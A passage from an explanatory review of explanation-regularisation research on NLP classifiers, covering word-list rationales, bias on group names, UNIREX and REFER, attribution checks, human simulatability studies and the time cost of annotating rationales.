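For sentiment, Joshi and colleagues also tried a less laborious substitute for marking up each sentence. They combined two dictionaries of emotional language, AFINN and SenticNet, into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases, and marked every listed word as important. About 93% of SST's training sentences contained something on the list. With Input×Gradient and absolute error, the list did about as well as per-sentence rationales on the unseen datasets, scoring 92.02 against 92.02 on Amazon, 94.10 against 94.55 on Yelp, and 95.83 against 95.50 on Movies.

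The word lists also seemed to match or beat individual rationales on the IMDb contrast set. These results may be unreliable, though, because several pairs of different configurations in the table have the same mean and standard deviation, which suggests copying errors. Word lists can mark "great" as important but can't show how "not" changes its meaning, and on the functional tests, only one word-list model (attention with absolute error) had a lower average failure rate than the baseline.

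Annotating fewer sentences also saves money. The best selection method was to choose the sentences where the ordinary classifier's top word scores were lowest, meaning that no word stood out much. The table shows accuracy on Movies for Input×Gradient with absolute error.

| Share of SST training sentences with rationales | Lowest top scores | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.50 | 92.39 |
| 15% | 95.33 | 86.22 |
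| 50% | 93.50 | 89.78 |
| 100% | 95.50 | 95.50 |

With rationales for only the best-chosen 5% of training sentences, about 350, results on the unseen datasets and the IMDb contrast set were close to those with every rationale. On the functional tests, only the full set beat ordinary training. Joshi and colleagues find it counterintuitive that 5% tended to do better than 15% or 50%. This is odd if the classifier is learning from the rationales, but with three runs per setting it may be noise. The team also timed annotators and concluded that, when time is short, adding rationales to existing examples helps more than labeling new ones.

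### Bias against group names

ER did the most harm in hate speech detection, where its purpose was clearest. Joshi and colleagues trained classifiers on Stormfront posts using the list of group names described above, and also tested them on tweets and Gab posts. To measure bias, they calculated the false positive rate (how often the classifier flags a harmless post) for posts that mention each group, and its distance from the overall rate. They then added up the distances, so a lower total means less bias.

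| Training | Stormfront | Tweets | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ER | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Absolute error | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Squared error | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| Order loss | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Huber loss and binary cross-entropy also increased bias on all three datasets. Order loss roughly halved it and raised accuracy on Gab from 89.43% to 92.84%. This is probably because the list only identifies words to ignore. If every other word is treated as important, absolute error pushes all their scores toward 1, including those of uninformative words like "the" and "of". Order loss only requires the group names to rank below the other words, which is all the list was meant to convey. Joshi and colleagues similarly conclude that a more relaxed criterion helps with fairness.

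### UNIREX as the source of rationales

UNIREX was the worst of the three sources for ER, although its extractor learns to highlight as people do. In the main results of Joshi and colleagues, all six criteria with UNIREX lowered accuracy on Amazon and F1 on e-SNLI, and five of the six lowered contrast consistency on IMDb. (A second table gives a higher Amazon figure for absolute error, slightly above the baseline.) With binary cross-entropy, which UNIREX itself uses to learn from human rationales, accuracy on Movies fell from 89.83 to 74.67 and IMDb consistency from 73.90 to 29.30. The results were also erratic, with squared error giving 82.50 on Movies and Huber loss 88.67, although the two differ only in weight.

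Joshi and colleagues suspect the cause is that they left out UNIREX's faithfulness training, which required too much computation. They trained the extractor only to match human rationales and to support the labeling task. Their explanation is plausible because, without the faithfulness losses, the extractor can learn to highlight "truly excellent" while the classifier keeps using "flick". In the version with a shared encoder, the extra task can also disrupt the classifier without teaching it anything useful.

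REFER, the UNIREX successor from Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, does include faithfulness training. If the shortcut were the only problem, learning from human rationales should help REFER on unfamiliar data. Its rationales improved on MNLI, with comprehensiveness rising from 0.212 to 0.310 and sufficiency improving from 0.206 to 0.109, but F1 fell from 74.80 to 74.13. Accuracy also fell slightly on both contrast sets and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch classifiers that rely on word overlap, where it went from 67.09% to 66.06%.

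In their abstract, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report better task accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Their comparison with and without human rationales shows only one gain, on 50 MNLI examples that they annotated themselves, where accuracy rose from 76% to 78%, a difference of one example. Faithfulness training may well prevent the damage seen in ER-Test, since REFER loses little accuracy, but it did not make human rationales improve predictions.

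### Does the classifier rely on the marked words?

The usual explanation for ER's gains is that a classifier that relies on the words people marked is less easily misled by accidental clues. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this explanation in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained the same network on SST with absolute error and ran each configuration 15 times.

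With that many runs, most of the gain disappeared. ER with Input×Gradient raised F1 on Movies from 91.01 to 91.11, whereas ER-Test had reported a gain of nearly six points in accuracy. With attention, F1 reached 93.10, and the gains on Yelp, IMDb and Amazon were all under one point. Ferreira and colleagues found that much of the average improvement came from fewer bad runs. That helps anyone who can train only once, but the benefit is much smaller than the gains ER-Test reported.

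They then checked which words the trained classifiers relied on, using scoring methods not used in training. This matters because a classifier can lower the penalty without changing how it classifies text. If training scores words by their attention in the last layer, the network can shift that attention to "truly excellent" after earlier layers have already determined the label "positive" from "flick".

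The table compares overlap with human rationales as measured by the method used in training and by DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through all the layers. Overlap is an AUC score, where 100 means that every marked word outranks every unmarked one and 50 is chance. "Forced" means that Ferreira and colleagues required the ER penalty to fall almost to its minimum. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from every layer.

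| Training | Overlap by the training method, before → after | Overlap by DecompX | SST test F1 | Movies F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ER | – | 57.5 | 94.36 | 91.01 |
| ER, last-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.33 | 93.10 |
| ER, Input×Gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.13 | 91.11 |
| Forced, last-layer attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.45 | 90.59 |
| Forced, attention rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.11 | 89.56 |
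| Forced, Input×Gradient | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.59 | 75.80 |

Ordinary ER with attention more than doubled the overlap with human rationales as measured by attention, but the overlap measured by DecompX stayed almost unchanged. With Input×Gradient, which is harder to satisfy superficially, the overlap hardly changed even when measured by Input×Gradient itself. Only forced training with attention rollout or Input×Gradient made the classifiers rely clearly more on the marked words, and those classifiers did worse on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews. Across individual runs, greater overlap with human rationales was not associated with better F1 on unfamiliar data.

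An appendix to the workshop version of ER-Test provides similar evidence. Joshi and colleagues warn that if the ER penalty does not fall during training, any slight gain in performance is "likely a mirage caused by lucky random seeds". With Input×Gradient and absolute error, their best combination for sentiment, the penalty fell by only about 1%. It fell by 18% with squared error and 48% with order loss, but both scored lower on Movies, at 90.00 and 84.50 respectively. Percentages for different formulas aren't strictly comparable, but if matching human rationales produced the gains, one would expect nearly the opposite pattern.

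Joshi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Samuel Carton, Surya Kanoria and Chenhao Tan as showing that closer agreement with human rationales does not always improve performance, and that some human rationales are more useful for prediction than others. Ferreira and colleagues note that Carton's group saw a similar trade-off between the two goals in a system with a separate explainer.

ER might instead work as a general restraint on training, making a run less likely to settle on a poor solution. Replacing the human rationales with randomly chosen words would test this. If the random words helped just as much, the human markings would not be the reason for the improvement. ER-Test includes no such control. Ferreira and colleagues, for their part, do not rule out every benefit from relying on marked words. They tested only sentiment, and forcing the penalty to its minimum is an extreme way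 to create that reliance. A classifier that must ignore nearly every unmarked word may lose useful context that it would keep if it relied on the marked words only a little more than usual.

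## Studies with human participants

Overlap with human rationales measures plausibility only indirectly, so Chan and colleagues also showed UNIREX's highlights to people. They randomly chose 50 SST test sentences and had five annotators judge highlights from four systems, along with the human rationales. In each sentence, every system highlighted as many tokens as people had marked, so none could gain by highlighting more.

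In the forward simulation task, annotators saw a sentence with highlights and guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative". They also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In a separate rating task, they also saw the model's prediction and scored from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fitted it.

The comparison included the Dual LM, A2R+P, and two other systems. One was a version of UNIREX that uses Integrated Gradients to highlight words instead of a trained extractor. The other, SGT+P, trains a classifier to keep its prediction when given only the words that Integrated Gradients highlights, and also uses human rationales in training.

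| Highlights shown | Correct guesses (%) | Confidence (1–4) | Fit with the prediction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 3.02 | – |
| UNIREX, Dual LM | 83.6 | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Human rationales | 81.2 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| SGT+P | 80.8 | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX, Integrated Gradients | 72.0 | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2 | 2.83 | 2.97 |

The Dual LM did best of the four systems on both tasks, and annotators thought its highlights fitted the predictions about as well as human ones did. Its lead in forward simulation is slim: of the 250 guesses for each system, 209 were correct for the Dual LM and 202 for SGT+P.

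Annotators who saw A2R+P's highlights guessed its predictions less accurately than they would have by flipping a coin, although the highlights closely match human rationales. A2R+P had learned from human rationales to highlight words that support the correct label. A reader who sees "fun" and "truly excellent" highlighted will guess "positive", and will be wrong if A2R+P predicted "negative". Chan and colleagues report that A2R+P often did predict the wrong label, and they call it a great example of how automatic plausibility scores can mislead. Annotators were also slightly more confident with A2R+P's highlights than with any other system's.

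The size of the failure is still puzzling. At its benchmark accuracy of 81.3% on SST, A2R+P would make about nine errors in 50, but it would have had to make roughly 30 to bring correct guesses down to 41%. Chan and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used an unusually bad training run for the user study.

### Guessing without highlights

Annotators guessed correctly most often (92.0%) when they saw no highlights, but Chan and colleagues scored this condition against the correct label rather than a model's prediction. The 92.0% therefore measures how well people can tell a positive review from a negative one, and only indirectly how well they can predict a classifier's output.

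A rough correction is possible for the Dual LM, which labels 93.8% of SST sentences correctly. With only two labels, a person's guess differs from the model's prediction only when exactly one of them is wrong. If people are wrong on 8.0% of sentences and the model on 6.2%, they can differ on at most 14.2%. Guesses made without highlights would therefore match the Dual LM's predictions at least 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for guesses made with its highlights. The gap is small, and the estimate assumes that the model was as accurate on the 50 sentences as on the whole test set, but the study gives no evidence that highlights help people predict the model's output.

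Chan and colleagues scored the condition with human rationales against the correct label too, which allows a direct comparison. Adding these highlights lowered the share of correct guesses from 92.0% to 81.2%. The 81.2% did not depend on any model's prediction, although Chan and colleagues take it as a sign that the correct label and the model's prediction can differ. Perhaps the highlights drew attention away from unmarked words, such as "but", that changed the meaning of the sentence.

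Annotators also disagreed a lot. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.25 for the guesses, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for the ratings of fit. If both labels were equally common among the guesses, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that two annotators agreed 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ratings look worse partly because Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. Even so, with agreement this low, a difference like 3.96 against 4.00 means very little.

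Sentiment classification is a poor test of whether explanations help, because people hardly need help with it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier human studies and found that nearly every type of explanation added almost nothing to what participants could already do on this task. Explanations could help more with detecting deceptive text, where both LIME highlights and similar examples carried useful information.

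### Predicting a model's answers

Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that avoids the scoring problem in the UNIREX study. The experiment tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own answers to yes-or-no questions. The 28 participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer an altered version. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" Participants guessed first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it, and Hong and Roth compared both guesses with GPT-4's actual answers.

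Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses out of 700. Mean confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. For questions whose new version added background facts, accuracy rose six points, but for those rewritten by GPT-3.5 it fell two points.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but they call the improvement "modest and uneven" and acknowledge that their sample was small. The rise in confidence is more worrying than they suggest. People became much surer of their guesses but were still wrong more than a third of the time. Sometimes a participant abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. These were written explanations from a large language model, so the result doesn't apply directly to UNIREX's highlights, but A2R+P's highlights also left people confident and wrong.

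Hong and Roth repeated the test with language models in place of people. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people. The averages for the models also include explanations written by two other systems. On the questions that people also answered, the model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Language models are cheaper than participants, but using them here would have greatly overstated how much the explanations help people.

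Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found another problem with such substitutes. They asked language models to predict a classifier's labels on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time, so always choosing the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the labels, which means they often made the same mistakes as the classifier. Word highlights, written rationales and lists of concepts usually added little. The clearest gains came with emotion labels that are easy to confuse, such as "anger" and "annoyance".

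Poché and colleagues recommend including extra examples that the classifier gets wrong. The UNIREX study would have benefited from this, because a random sample of 50 SST sentences should contain only about three that the Dual LM mislabels, too few to show whether its highlights help people notice an error.

### Answering questions with a model's help

Ren's group later studied whether rationales help people with the task itself. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested free-text rationales, which are explanations in ordinary sentences. They chose two sets of questions that people don't already answer better than language models. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and OpenBookQA has multiple-choice science questions. Participants answered a question, read a rationale from one of three language models, and answered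 again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer.

| Majority answer | StrategyQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after ("useful") | 17.83 | 15.26 |
| Wrong after ("not useful") | 35.00 | 54.88 |
| Right before and after ("unsure") | 47.16 | 29.85 |

Fewer than one rationale in five corrected a wrong answer. Joshi and colleagues say that many of the "not useful" rationales misled people, but that category includes both people who were wrong before reading the rationale and stayed wrong, and people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. Without separate figures, we can't calculate whether the rationales raised or lowered accuracy overall. On StrategyQA, they lowered it if they turned more than 17.83% of answers from right to wrong.

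A rationale could be useful even if it was false. In one example, the question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but still led people to the correct answer, "yes".

The usual automatic measures hardly predicted which rationales would help. On StrategyQA, the association between a rationale's usefulness and whether the model had answered correctly was only 0.035 by Theil's U, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. Similarity to a human-written rationale was also a weak predictor, with a correlation ratio of 0.041. UNIREX's overlap scores also measure similarity to human rationales, though for highlighted words, so the weak correlation is another reason not to treat them as a measure of usefulness.

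Useful rationales helped people answer related questions, including ones that required similar reasoning. Joshi and colleagues used this finding to design GEN-U, an automatic score that measures whether a rationale helps another language model answer such questions. GEN-U's association with usefulness to people was higher, at 0.227, but still weak. When they trained the smallest of their three models to score well on GEN-U, the share of useful rationales rose from 15.06% to 17.01% and the share of "not useful" ones fell from 44.10% to 40.20%. The model's own accuracy dropped from 67.03% to 65.06%.

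### The time it takes to write rationales

ER needs people to produce rationales, and they could spend that time labeling more examples instead. In ER-Test, Joshi and colleagues compared the two uses of time. They hired 178 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and timed them on 200 SST sentences, with three workers per sentence. Workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a sentence, 110 seconds to mark a rationale for a sentence with a known label, and 263 seconds to do both.

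These times seem long for single sentences, and they don't fit the pay. Joshi and colleagues paid 25 cents per label, which at 141 seconds each comes to about $6.40 an hour, yet they say all workers received at least $16 an hour. Either they made up the difference, or the recorded times include idle time. The work appears good. Kappa for the labels was 0.74 when workers only labeled and 0.70 when they also marked rationales, and a small repeat with nine computer science students showed similar trends.

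Joshi and colleagues then worked out how many annotations workers could produce in each amount of time. Every classifier started with 1,000 labeled sentences. Extra time spent on labels, or on labels and rationales together, added new sentences, while extra time spent on rationales alone added highlights to the original 1,000. Workers had annotated only 200 sentences, so Joshi and colleagues filled the larger training sets with annotations that SST already had. They trained the classifiers with Input×Gradient and absolute error.

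They report that, on unseen datasets, 30 minutes of annotating rationales worked about as well as 24 hours of labeling. That would make 16 rationales about as useful as 615 labels. They show these results only in graphs, but give exact figures for the IMDb contrast set. The table shows contrast consistency, with the number of annotated sentences in parentheses. The classifier with no extra annotation scored 71.84.

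| Extra time | Labels only | Rationales only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68.17 (4) | 73.82 (5) | 65.00 (2) |
| 30 minutes | 68.74 (13) | 72.15 (16) | 65.22 (7) |
| 5 hours | 71.58 (128) | 72.40 (163) | 74.48 (68) |
| 24 hours | 71.56 (615) | 73.39 (783) | 70.67 (328) |
| 48 hours | 77.12 (1,229) | 73.39 (1,556) | 78.74 (657) |

On this test, 30 minutes of rationales, 24 hours of labels and no additional annotation all give scores within a point of one another, and the standard deviations between runs range from 4 to 9 points. With 48 hours, labels are clearly ahead of rationales, and labels with rationales score highest. On SST's own development data, 30 minutes of rationales raised accuracy from 91.00% to 91.23%, while 24 hours of labels raised it to 92.42%.

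Much of the variation at small budgets must be chance. Four more labels can hardly lower the consistency of a classifier trained on 1,000 examples by almost four points. On the functional tests, the best labels-only result by far came from adding just 13 labels. Joshi and colleagues suggest that new labels initially do harm because their workers judged sentences differently from SST's original annotators. This difference can't explain much if the added labels came from SST.

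The rationales-only results for 24 and 48 hours are identical, including the standard deviations, and so are those on the development data. The 48-hour figures look like a copy of the 24-hour ones, probably because 48 hours would be enough time for 1,556 rationales and only 1,000 sentences were available. Annotating all 1,000 would still have produced a different training set from the 783 at 24 hours.

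The accompanying text also contradicts the table. Joshi and colleagues write that rationales alone lowered performance at every budget below 48 hours and improved it significantly at 48. In the table, rationales keep performance above the starting score at every budget, and labels follow the pattern they describe. They probably confused the two names.

Joshi and colleagues' more cautious conclusion is that rationales suit small budgets and labels suit large ones. The figures are compatible with this, but three runs per setting are too few to establish it. In the abstract of the EMNLP version, they state without qualification that rationale annotation is "more time-efficient than label annotation" for improving out-of-distribution performance. They dropped that sentence from the abstract in their February 2023 revision but kept the claim in the body.
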